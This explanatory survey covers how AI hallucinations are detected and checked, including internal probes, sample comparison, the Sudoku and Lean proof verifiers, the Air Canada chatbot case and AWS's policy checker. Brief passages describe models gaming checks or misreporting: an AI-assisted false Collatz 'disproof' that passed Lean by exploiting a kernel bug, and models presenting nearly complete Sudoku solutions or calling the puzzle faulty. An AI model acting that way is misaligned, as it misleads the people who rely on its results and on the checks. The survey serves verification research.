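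Hussain and Kantarcioglu found another shortcut in HaluEval, a popular test set in which, as detectors commonly use it, the prompt contains both the right answer and the invented one. A program that only compares the wording of the two scored 0.98. The researchers' own probe scored 0.96 on this version and 0.62 when the model had to write its answers freely. On another dataset, HaluBench, their probe and an older one both reached 0.91, but wording alone scored 0.77 there. On RAGTruth, most of their 22 methods were close to chance. (The text of the paper puts all of them between 0.43 and 0.57, while its results table also includes scores of 0.39 and 0.78.)

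M R Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove such shortcuts from the training data. They appended "True" or "False" to each of a model's answers and trained the probe to predict whether that word was accurate. Right and wrong answers each appeared equally often with both words, so the probe couldn't rely on an answer's length or style and had to use whatever the model computes about correctness.

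The probes were trained only on trivia questions, for three small models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. They scored 0.69 to 0.76 on new trivia questions, 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval without its supplied passages, and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. In five of the six tests outside the training data, the new probes beat ordinary ones. Some of the signal therefore carries over to new questions, but it is weak. Even on the trivia questions, the probes were wrong in 31% to 37% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

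### Flagging invented names as the model writes

A single score for a whole answer is of limited use if the answer is a page long and only one citation in it is false. Obeso and colleagues therefore trained probes that score every token as the model produces it. The probe computes

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

where hᵢ is the network's internal activity at token i, w and b are learned weights, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The score of a name, date or citation is the highest score among its tokens.

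Training such a probe requires a label for each name, date and citation in an answer. To get these labels, the researchers had several models write long, detailed answers, then had Claude Sonnet 4 look up each item on the web and mark it as supported or not. They trained the main probes on about 25,000 answers, some of them short. A stronger version also adds small trainable parts to the model itself, which can slightly change what the model writes.

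The table shows results for the stronger version on Llama 3.3 70B. The last column gives the share of hallucinations that the probe catches when the threshold allows false alarms on 10% of the genuine items.

| Test | AUROC | Caught at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.90 | 72% |
| Long medical answers, not in training | 0.91 | 71% |
| Mathematics problems, not in training | 0.88 | 65% |

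Semantic entropy, adapted to long answers, caught 39% on the first test and 26% on the second. The mathematics result is surprising because the solutions contain few names to invent, so the probe had to detect wrong reasoning instead. These probes carried over to new subjects far better than those trained on RAGTruth, perhaps because their training data covered many subjects and marked exactly where each error was.

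Suppose a long answer contains 100 names, dates and citations, of which 10 are invented. At these rates the probe flags about 7 of the invented ones and 9 of the 90 genuine ones, so more than half of its warnings are false. About 97% of the items it accepts are genuine, compared with 90% of the original 100. In a separate test on SimpleQA, the system stopped and abstained whenever a token's score passed a threshold. To reduce hallucinations meaningfully, it had to give up about half of its correct answers. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes are not yet reliable enough for practical use.

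The probes also target names rather than the relations between them, so they would probably miss an error like Keefe's misuse of the houseboat case.

### Comparing an answer with a source

When a source does exist, an entailment model can test an answer against it. This is a language model, often a small one, that takes two texts and outputs whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Given a consultation transcript and a sentence from the note, it tests whether the sentence is faithful to the transcript. Unlike a rule that traces numbers, it can in principle reject "no chest pain" when the patient reported chest pain.

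The recent comparisons use entailment models to check an answer against the generator's other samples instead of the source. This method, called SelfCheckGPT, treats the answer as suspect if they contradict it. Li and colleagues report scores of 0.61 to 0.71 for the method on RAGTruth and 0.59 to 0.70 on summaries. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found only 0.54 on RAGTruth, with a larger model and ten samples. These figures do not show how well the same entailment model would do with the source document, which does not share the generator's mistakes.

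An LLM judge can also make the comparison, and it can look for the source itself. To measure the accuracy of the judge that produced their labels, Obeso and colleagues paraphrased passages from Wikipedia, planted 904 factual errors in 100 of them, and had Claude check the result with web search. It found 729 of the errors (81%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. In a smaller check of 50 items, a person agreed with its labels 84% of the time. Since the researchers trained and scored the probes on such labels, the probes' measured accuracy is also uncertain.

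That judge was a frontier model with web access. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), a smaller LLM judge, built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.418, which is worse than chance. The paper attributes this to its single, untuned prompt, so the score is weak evidence of how a well-prompted judge would perform. It is still a reason for developers to test a judge on labeled examples before relying on it.

### When every sample is wrong in the same way

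All the methods that compare samples treat agreement as a sign of truth. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well detectors work when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. They took science and trivia questions that a model had answered wrongly and drew 15 more samples for each. If all 15 meant the same as the original answer, they called the error self-consistent. They then tested detectors separately on these errors and on the rest, using four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

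Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones. Scores below 0.5 are expected because a self-consistent error has an entropy near zero, while some correct answers vary a little from sample to sample, so the detector tends to rate the correct answers as riskier.

Probes do not depend on disagreement between samples, but they also did worse on self-consistent errors. When Tan and colleagues trained probes on one of the two subjects and tested them on the other, the probes scored between 0.69 and 0.79 on these errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.92 on inconsistent ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) takes such results as evidence that the model often lacks the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones. The probe results support a weaker claim, since even the lowest score, 0.69,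 is well above chance. However, a model that learned a common misconception from its training data may process it much as it processes a fact.

Across nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. If that trend continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but sampling will catch a smaller share of those that remain.

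Long answers also produce consistent errors because, once a false statement is in the text, such as the one about Murakami's Nobel Prize, the samples tend to continue from it in the same way. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied long answers by four small Qwen3 models and compared the first false claim in each run of false claims with those that directly followed it. The later claims had 28% to 34% lower semantic entropy, although there were almost four times as many of them.

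A second model helps because different models tend to make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore had another model read each answer, trained a probe on that model's internal activity and combined its score with the original probe's. This raised the results on self-consistent errors in the other subject from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88. *Grounding Probes* uses only the second model's internal activity, so it can check generators whose internal activity is not public. Both methods would still miss errors that the two models learned from the same misconception.

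### Use without a specification

Despite these limits, people can use sampling on questions for which nobody has written a specification. It doesn't need labeled examples, a database or access to the model's internals. A system can respond to a high score by refusing to answer, warning the user or searching for documents, and a reviewer can use the scores to choose which answers to read first.

On trivia questions answered by Llama 3.3 70B, semantic entropy caught 55% of the wrong answers at a false-alarm rate of 10%. If 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, as before, a system with those rates would hold back 55 wrong answers and 90 right ones. The error rate among the accepted answers would fall from 10% to 5.3%, still far above the 0.6% that the checker in the earlier example achieved with the same recall. But a person who reviewed the 145 held answers would find an error in 38% of them, compared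 with 10% of answers picked at random.

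## Puzzles and proofs, where rules can check the whole answer

A program can determine whether a completed Sudoku is correct, whereas comparing samples only estimates how likely an answer is to be wrong. A grid is correct if each row, column and 3×3 box contains every digit from 1 to 9 and the digits printed in the puzzle are unchanged. A rule-based checker can test all of this in about a millionth of a second. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, use Sudoku to argue that where such a check exists, no neural network's answer should reach a user without it.

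### Why average accuracy is not enough

Checking a solution can take much less computation than finding one. On an n × n grid, the work of checking grows in proportion to n², the number of cells. Solving is NP-complete, which means roughly that a program can check a proposed solution quickly, but every known method of finding one takes exponentially long in the worst case.

The other premise is that accuracy is measured over a set of answers, so it can't show whether a particular one is right. A network that is right 99.9% of the time gets one grid in a thousand wrong, with no reliable sign of which one. Checking a grid against the rules shows whether that grid is right.

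High accuracy can also disappear when the puzzles change. In *SATNet*, Wang, Donti and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 9,000 Sudokus without giving it the rules, and it solved 98.3% of 1,000 new ones. It did equally well when they scrambled the order of the cells, which they took as evidence that it had learned the rules. But those puzzles had 31 to 42 digits filled in. Kong and colleagues report that SATNet's accuracy was 3.2% on puzzles with 17 to 34 digits. The rules were the same in both tests, so what the network had learned depended on how full the grid was.

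AKOrN, the best purely neural system in the comparison, solved only 89.5% of the sparser puzzles, even though it made 4,096 attempts at each one and chose among them by a vote.

### The proposer-verifier-solver loop

The idea of pairing a language model with a strict checker is older. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argued that language models cannot plan by themselves but are useful for suggesting plans, which external verifiers then test against a formal model of the task. Kong and colleagues build on this with a loop of three programs:

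1. The proposer, a neural network, fills in the grid.
2. The verifier tests the grid against the rules. If it passes, the system returns it.
3. If it fails, the verifier lists the violations, for example that two cells in row 3 both contain a 5. The system adds this list to the proposer's input, and the proposer tries again.
4. After a fixed number of failures, a conventional solver takes over. It finds a solution or proves that none exists.

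The system returns an answer only if the verifier accepts it or the solver produces it, so it never returns an invalid grid, however bad the network is. Kong and colleagues contrast this with a chatbot that decides when to use a solver. It may answer without calling the solver, translate the problem wrongly, or ignore the result.

The guarantee covers only what the verifier tests. The checking procedure in the paper's appendix compares every row, column and box with the digits 1 to 9, but it never compares the grid with the digits given in the puzzle. A network that returned the same valid grid for every puzzle would pass each time, despite making a faithfulness error. Checking each given digit against the grid would fix this, but the omission shows how easy it is to leave a requirement out of a specification when everyone takes it for granted.

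Sudoku also does little to show the loop's value, because conventional software solves ordinary 9×9 puzzles easily. By the paper's figures, a fast solver needs about 42 microseconds for the hardest puzzles, while a neural network needs about 10 milliseconds to propose an answer. Calling the solver first would be more than 200 times as fast, and the answer would be just as certain. The network is useful where solvers are slow or cannot read the input. In NeurASP, another system in the comparison, a network reads digits from images and a logic solver then solves the puzzle. Its grids always obey the rules, but if the network misreads a digit, the solver works on a different puzzle from the one in the image.

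A better example is planning a delivery route that visits 100 stops, each within its own time window. Kong and colleagues cite neural systems whose routes missed at least one window 38.22% of the time, and a later system that reduced this to 0.03% by repairing its routes in up to ten rounds. Checking whether a route is feasible takes little computation, but a route that meets every time window can still be much longer than necessary.

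The programming example is weaker. GPT-4's success rate on a set of coding problems rose from 80% to 91% when it revised its programs after running tests, but GPT-4 had written those tests itself, and a wrong program can pass a badly chosen test.

### Three conditions

Kong and colleagues confine their claim to tasks that meet three conditions:

- The task has hard constraints that someone can specify.
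- Checking an answer is cheap compared with finding one.
- Violations are costly.

Flight scheduling meets these conditions well because the law sets limits on duty hours and required rest. Legal research meets the first condition only in part. A program can test whether a cited case exists, but not whether the case supports the lawyer's claim. For mixed tasks like this, Kong and colleagues recommend checking the parts that rules can cover. In drug discovery, for example, a program can enforce the rules of chemical bonding while a network estimates toxicity. This is sensible as long as nobody treats passing the bonding check as evidence that the drug is safe.

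### If the generator is almost always right

Kong and colleagues answer the objection that better models will make the checker unnecessary by noting that GPT-5 solved only 33% of Sudoku-Bench. *Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku and colleagues, 2025) collected 100 Sudoku variants with unusual extra rules, and the best model in the original tests solved fewer than 15%. Sakana AI (2025), the company behind the benchmark, described a typical failure at the time, in which a model placed digits that each looked consistent, ran into a contradiction late in the puzzle, and then either presented an almost complete solution or responded that the puzzle was faulty.

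Those results are a weak basis for predictions, because models have improved quickly since. Models released before late 2024 solved almost none of the puzzles in *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026). OpenAI's o3 solved 3% in early 2025, and scores rose steeply from November 2025. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports a similar change within one year. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 solved none of 200 very hard Sudokus and none of 200 Snowflake puzzles, which are another type. By October, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved hard Snowflake puzzles almost every time.

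The very hard Sudokus still gave these models trouble. Of 50 puzzles, Claude Opus 5.5 ran out of its output allowance on 14, and technical errors ended 6 attempts by GPT-6 Astra and 11 by GPT-6.1 Sol, some after as long as 52 minutes. Their solve rates therefore cannot exceed 72%, 88% and 78% respectively. These failures wasted only time and money, since a user who receives no grid cannot rely on a false one.

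Kong and colleagues also cite the theorem by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli that every computable model must hallucinate. The theorem adds nothing here because there are only finitely many 9×9 puzzles, and conventional solvers already get all of them right.

Suppose, then, that a future model solves 99.9% of puzzles. An exact checker has a recall of 100% and a false-positive rate of zero, so the precision of what it accepts is 100% whatever the model's error rate. It also avoids the false alarms that make an imperfect checker tiresome when the generator is good, because every grid it holds back is wrong. Whether to run it is a matter of cost. If p is the share of wrong answers, L the loss from acting on one and c the cost of a check, the check is worthwhile when

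p × L > c

With one error in a million and a loss of $10,000 per error, pL is one cent. A microsecond of computing costs far less than that. But if each check took an hour of an expert's time, it would cost more than it saved. The argument for checking therefore still holds for very accurate generators when checking is nearly free, but it weakens as checking gets more expensive.

Kong and colleagues say a purely neural system would refute their thesis if it broke the rules on fewer than 1% of puzzles in a preregistered benchmark whose puzzles differ from the training data. The system cannot use a solver or checker, or have the rules built into its structure. A language model may well achieve this, which would disprove the claim that networks break down on unfamiliar puzzles. But a system could meet this standard and still produce nine bad grids in a thousand, all of which the microsecond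 check would find.

### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematical proofs can be millions of steps long, and a program can check every step. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which people write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to verify. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lecture 14*, describe its design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. It works like this:

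1. An author states a theorem in Lean's language.
2. The author, who may be a person or a language model, writes a proof, usually as a series of short commands.
3. A program called the elaborator expands the commands into a proof term, an expression that contains every step and names each axiom, definition or earlier theorem it uses.
4. The kernel works through the term and computes, from the fixed rules of Lean's logic, which statement the term proves. It accepts the proof only if that statement matches the one the author claimed.

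LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* gives a minimal example, a proof that 1 + 1 = 2. The proof is the single command "rfl", short for reflexivity, which proves an equation when both sides compute to the same value. Lean's kernel evaluates each side, gets 2 both times and accepts the proof. The same command fails for 1 + 1 = 3.

Suppose a language model hallucinates in the middle of a long proof. If it cites a theorem that does not exist, Lean reports an error, much as a citation lookup would. If it cites a real theorem about odd primes and applies it to all primes, the proof term needs a proof that the prime is odd. The model cannot supply one for the prime 2, so the kernel rejects the term. A citation checker misses the equivalent error, a real court ruling misapplied, because rulings are written in English. The conditions and conclusion of every Lean theorem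 are written in formal logic, so the kernel can test whether the theorem supports the step.

An author can still get around the kernel by leaving steps out or assuming them. Lean has a placeholder for missing proofs, "sorry", and authors can add their own axioms. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore recommends checking that the whole project compiles, that the compiled files include the main theorem, and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. Comparator, a tool in Lean's package registry, automates part of this checking. It takes one file with the statement, another with the proof, and a list of permitted axioms.

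This strictness lowers recall, because the kernel rejects a correct argument that skips a step, and nearly every published proof skips many. Language models have made a big difference because writing out the steps used to take people years.

The kernel is also software and can have bugs. In July 2026 an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture passed Lean's check by exploiting a bug in the kernel. The conjecture states that every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. The proof also passed an outdated version of the independent checker nanoda, which had a different bug. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the developers pushed a fix an hour after someone isolated the problem.

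In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubted that a second checker helps and knew of no case in which one had caught an error the first had missed. Two days later, de Moura's postmortem gave some evidence that a second checker can help. A search with a cybersecurity AI had found several more mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

Lean has since added stronger protection. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one of the new checkers, con-leche, comes with a formal proof of consistency, though faults in the compiler or other supporting software could still affect it. In *Riemann con leche*, its developer, Breitner (2026), recounts that mathematicians used it in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

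### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. Wiles took a year to repair it, with help from Richard Taylor. The published proof was 129 pages long.

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean (Anthropic, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*). The proof has 13 million lines of code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who had started a community project to formalize the same theorem, confirmed that the proof relies on nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics.

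The agents made mistakes. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a companion document, includes excerpts from their reasoning. On the third day, an agent planned part of the argument around a claim about the coefficients of certain functions. Another agent pointed out that the claim was wrong, and the first one dropped the plan. Agents also reviewed most statements before trying to prove them, and found several false ones early. These reviews saved time, but the result's correctness does not depend on them, because the kernel would have rejected any proof that relied on the false claim.

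People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Comparator confirmed that this line matches the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main community library, and nanoda checked the proof as well. A reader can therefore find out what the agents proved by reading that line and the definitions of whole numbers, addition and powers, without reading the 13 million lines.

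Checking a proof of this size takes less work than writing it, but it still takes a lot of computing power. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, Buzzard recalls that his own computer ran out of memory. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel tests whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot test whether that statement says what its author meant. Buzzard's post gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

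∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This error is harmless because Lean will not accept a proof of a false statement.

A slip that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the author excludes zero but writes "there is an n ≥ 3" instead of "for every n ≥ 3". The new statement is true, and Fermat's own proof of the case n = 4 establishes it. Lean would accept a short, correct proof, and the author could still name the result "FermatsLastTheorem". The specification is wrong even though no step in the proof is hallucinated, and only someone who reads the statement and knows the intended theorem can find the mistake.

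Such mismatches occur in practice. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard estimates in his post that for about 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who sees a Lean file beside a paper could easily assume it did.

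The written proof and the formal one can also differ. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up. They conclude that the Lean proof does not correspond to OpenAI's written argument. This mismatch means that Lean's check of the formal proof is no evidence for the written argument, which is what most mathematicians will read, but it does not make the formal proof invalid.

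They also prove that no computer program can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose in every case. This is a worst-case result, so it does not show how often translation fails in practice. Everyday policies are likely to be harder to translate, because mathematical prose is unusually precise.

Some statements are too long to check at a glance. In October, Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. Its agents wrote 43.1 million lines in 24 days. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that the agents had to resolve. One was a problem in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, according to *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues.

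The meaning of the final statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. They include the definitions of all 26 sporadic groups, the exceptions that fit no general family. Mathlib still lacks most of these definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the 26 carefully, and considers the proof's existence the best evidence that they are right. The proof is good evidence because if a definition described the wrong group, a real one would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false and the kernel would reject any proof of it. But if a definition were too broad and included groups that do not belong, the theorem would only become easier to prove, and the kernel would accept the proof.

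## Checking chatbot answers against a company policy written in logic

A company's refund rules are harder to translate into logic than a theorem is, but companies have a financial reason to try. On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. But the reply linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow requests after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid $1,630.36 for two one-way flights and applied for a partial refund, which Air Canada refused.

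In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He held that the airline is responsible for everything on its website and that customers need not check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt $812.02, including interest and fees.

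Courts elsewhere have also held companies responsible for their software's answers. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) reports a ruling on the summaries that Google's search engine generates. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), regulators and insurers are making businesses pay when a chatbot invents an answer that sounds like policy.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so we can't tell whether a generative model wrote the reply. The mistake still has the form of a faithfulness error, because the reply contradicted the correct rule on the airline's own website. A checker that compared the two could have caught it.

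### Turning a policy into rules

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing company, sells a checker of this kind called Automated Reasoning checks, or ARc. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain how it works with an invented policy on admission to a park:

- Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
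- Visitors over 65 get a 40% discount, but any discount carries a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half of the final admission in credits. A credit is worth $1, costs $0.60 and comes in packs of five. Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25%.
- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

ARc first splits the policy document into passages. A language model picks out the statements in each passage that logic can express, and writes variables and rules for them. The low-season price becomes

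(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))

which means that if it is the low season, the admission fee equals 0.75 times the base fee. If a rule contains a syntax error, the software returns it to the model for repair. It then merges variables from different passages that appear to mean the same thing. The result is a policy model, which serves as the specification for all later checks.

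Because a language model wrote the rules, people should vet them. The software flags variables that no rule uses and rules that contradict each other. It can also use fixed templates to display each rule in plain English, so that no language model can introduce a mistake at that stage.

Users can test the policy model in two ways. They can enter a question and answer with the expected verdict. If the actual verdict differs, either the rules or the translation of the answer could be at fault. They can also have a logic solver generate scenarios from the rules, then mark whether each one could really happen. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) demonstrates this second test with a mortgage policy. The test involves no translation from English, so a mismatch must come from the rules. The user has to know the mortgage business but doesn't have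 to read logic.

### From an answer to a verdict

Suppose a visitor over 65 has $35.40 to spend in the low season and asks whether that is enough to get in. The chatbot answers, "No, $35.40 is not enough." ARc translates the exchange into premises, P, and a conclusion, C:

P: the visitor is a senior, it is the low season, and the total fund is $35.40.
C: the park does not allow entry.

Three language models make this translation independently, and a solver compares the results. A claim's confidence score is the share of the three translations that imply "if P, then C" without contradicting P. If two translations imply that the park refuses entry and the third implies that it allows entry, the first claim scores 2/3 and the second 1/3. By default, ARc requires all three to agree.

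The solver then tests the claim by looking for values that satisfy the rules and the premises but make the conclusion false. If it proves that there are none, the conclusion follows.

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and premises imply the conclusion |
| Invalid | The rules and premises imply that the conclusion is false |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion could be true or false under the rules and premises |
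| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few translations agree |
| No translations | The models cannot express the text in the policy's variables |
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long |

Only "valid" counts as approval. For the park, the result depends on whether the visitor buys credits:

| Step | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
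| Low-season admission | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount (40% or 25%) | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the $10 processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| What the visitor spends before tax | $32.50 | $9 for credits + $23.125 in cash = $32.125 |
| With 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

If the visitor buys credits, they get in with six cents left over. The solver therefore returns "satisfiable", along with one scenario in which the visitor gets in and one in which the visitor does not. Most people would call the chatbot's answer wrong, because the visitor can choose to buy credits. But the translation doesn't specify whether the visitor buys them, so the solver does not return "invalid".

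An and colleagues also gave the problem to two language models as judges, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are no longer current. Both approved the chatbot's answer. Using credits would reduce the discount, and both models' responses gave this as the reason credits could not help, without calculating the price.

However, the solver's result depends on how the policy is interpreted. ARc treated "final expense" as the amount the visitor spends, including the $9 for credits. If the tax applied to the full admission price of $38.125 instead, the total with credits would be $35.94 and the chatbot would be right. The policy's wording allows either interpretation, and only the park can say which it meant.

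Moffatt's case could be checked without arithmetic, using rules that include one saying completed travel rules out a bereavement fare. The premises would be that the customer has traveled and is applying within 90 days. ARc would label the conclusion that the customer qualifies "invalid", but it would not have blocked the reply. AWS's product documentation, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, explains that ARc only reports its findings. The company's own software has to decide whether to send, rewrite or withhold the answer.

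### What the 99% measures

AWS advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy" in the title of its 2025 announcement and "up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct responses" in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). An and colleagues' own results do not support the second claim as most readers would understand it, which is that the checker recognizes nearly all correct answers.

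The researchers tested ARc on ConditionalQA-logic, a set of 563 questions and answers about policy documents. The documents' conditions support 377 of the answers. They made most of the other 186 by altering correct answers, for example by removing a necessary condition or reversing yes and no. They ran each item three times, for 1,689 decisions in all, using policy models that nobody had vetted.

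| Checker | Right answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Soundness | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, all three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| ARc, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 93.2% | 16.9% |
| ARc, one translation only | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Three LLM judges, unanimous | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
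| One LLM judge with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 93.0% | 89.2% | 86.3% |

The figure above 99% is soundness, which An and colleagues define as

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)

ARc's soundness is 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. The denominator includes every answer the checker held back, so a checker that approves nothing scores 100%. Soundness also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If a chatbot gets one answer in a hundred wrong, a checker that approves everything scores 99%.

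ARc's accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were correct, was 42.4%. Rejecting every answer would have scored 33.0%, and SelfCheckGPT scored 83.8%. AWS's announcements do not describe the test behind their figure, and since it is stated as "up to", it could come from a better result on another policy. AWS most likely reported soundness as accuracy in its marketing.

An and colleagues say they chose soundness because their customers, who run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day, wanted to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. They acknowledge that soundness rewards abstention, so they also report recall. But someone who receives an approved answer needs to know how likely that answer is to be wrong, which depends on precision. Of ARc's approved answers, 5.6% were wrong, compared with 7.3% for the judge with extended thinking. ARc's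 figure comes from only ten errors, some of which may be the same question in different runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

ARc's false-positive rate is 1.8%, compared with the judge's 8.8%. Much of that gap comes from ARc approving fewer answers, both right and wrong. It made 39 fewer wrong approvals than the judge but held back 453 more right answers. On this benchmark, ARc is the better choice only if a wrong approval does more than about 12 times as much harm as holding back a right answer.

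A third of the benchmark's answers are wrong, and a company probably wouldn't deploy a chatbot with that error rate. If the chatbot got 10% wrong and the checkers' rates stayed the same, ARc would prevent about 7 more wrong approvals per 1,000 answers than the judge, but it would also hold back about 360 more right answers. The break-even ratio would rise to about 52. If every wrong approval cost $812, as Moffatt's did, ARc would be cheaper than the judge only if each needless transfer to staff cost less than about $16. A bank that wrongly promised a customer an interest-free mortgage would lose far more than $812, so ARc could well be worth the extra transfers there.

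Comparing three translations accounts for much of the low recall. The comparison removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals that ARc made with a single translation, but also 148 of the 317 right ones. An older system, LINC, approved even fewer answers, 75 right and one wrong, and could not translate 696 of the 1,689 items.

All these figures may differ in practice. An and colleagues point out that mechanically altered answers may not resemble chatbots' real errors. The judge with extended thinking was Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, and newer models should be better at both judging and translating answers.

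### Revising the answers that fail

Low recall does less harm if the chatbot can revise an answer until it passes. The two park scenarios, for instance, give a language model enough information to change the answer to "Not unless you pay partly with credits." An and colleagues tested this kind of revision on customer-facing policies from six businesses, after people had vetted the policy models. The share of valid answers rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds of revision.

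How often the model fixed an answer depended on why the answer had failed. Within five rounds, it fixed 83% of the invalid answers and 69% of the satisfiable ones, but only 25% of those with ambiguous translations and none of those marked impossible. An ambiguous translation often means that two variables in the policy model overlap in meaning. Rewording the answer then doesn't help much, and someone has to correct the policy model.

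The gains were smaller on ConditionalQA-logic with unvetted rules, where the share of valid answers rose from 10.5% to 23.6% after ten rounds. ARc itself determined which revised answers were valid, and repeated revision gives a wrong answer several chances to be approved. This risk can be checked on 14 questions that human annotators had marked as unanswerable from the document. After revision, ARc approved answers to one of them. A panel of three LLM judges, giving its own feedback, approved answers to 9, and three single-judge methods approved answers to all 14.

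That result favors ARc, but it comes from only 14 questions. The panel of judges rejected about 43% of the revised answers that ARc had approved. This is weak evidence against those answers, because the same panel also rejects most correct answers.

### Errors in the policy model

An and colleagues followed in detail the vetting of one policy, the refund rules of the airline Ryanair. An early rule denied refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, and a later passage made an exception for passengers denied boarding. The language model translated both as rules without exceptions, so a passenger denied boarding was both eligible and ineligible for a refund. When ARc checked a correct answer about denied boarding, it returned "impossible" and listed the two conflicting rules, so the reviewer could see what to fix.

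Other problems were in the airline's own text. Passengers "may be entitled" to a refund after a delay of at least five hours, but it is unclear whether this applies to someone who waited and then took the flight, and only the airline can clarify it.

The vetting took several hours. On 62 test questions, it raised recall from 25.0% to 45.5% and reduced the number of wrong approvals from two to zero, for a soundness of 100%. But only 18 of the answers were wrong, and a checker that approves one wrong answer in ten would still stop all 18 about 15% of the time. The reviewers had also used some of the tests while revising the rules, and only about a third of the tests were new.

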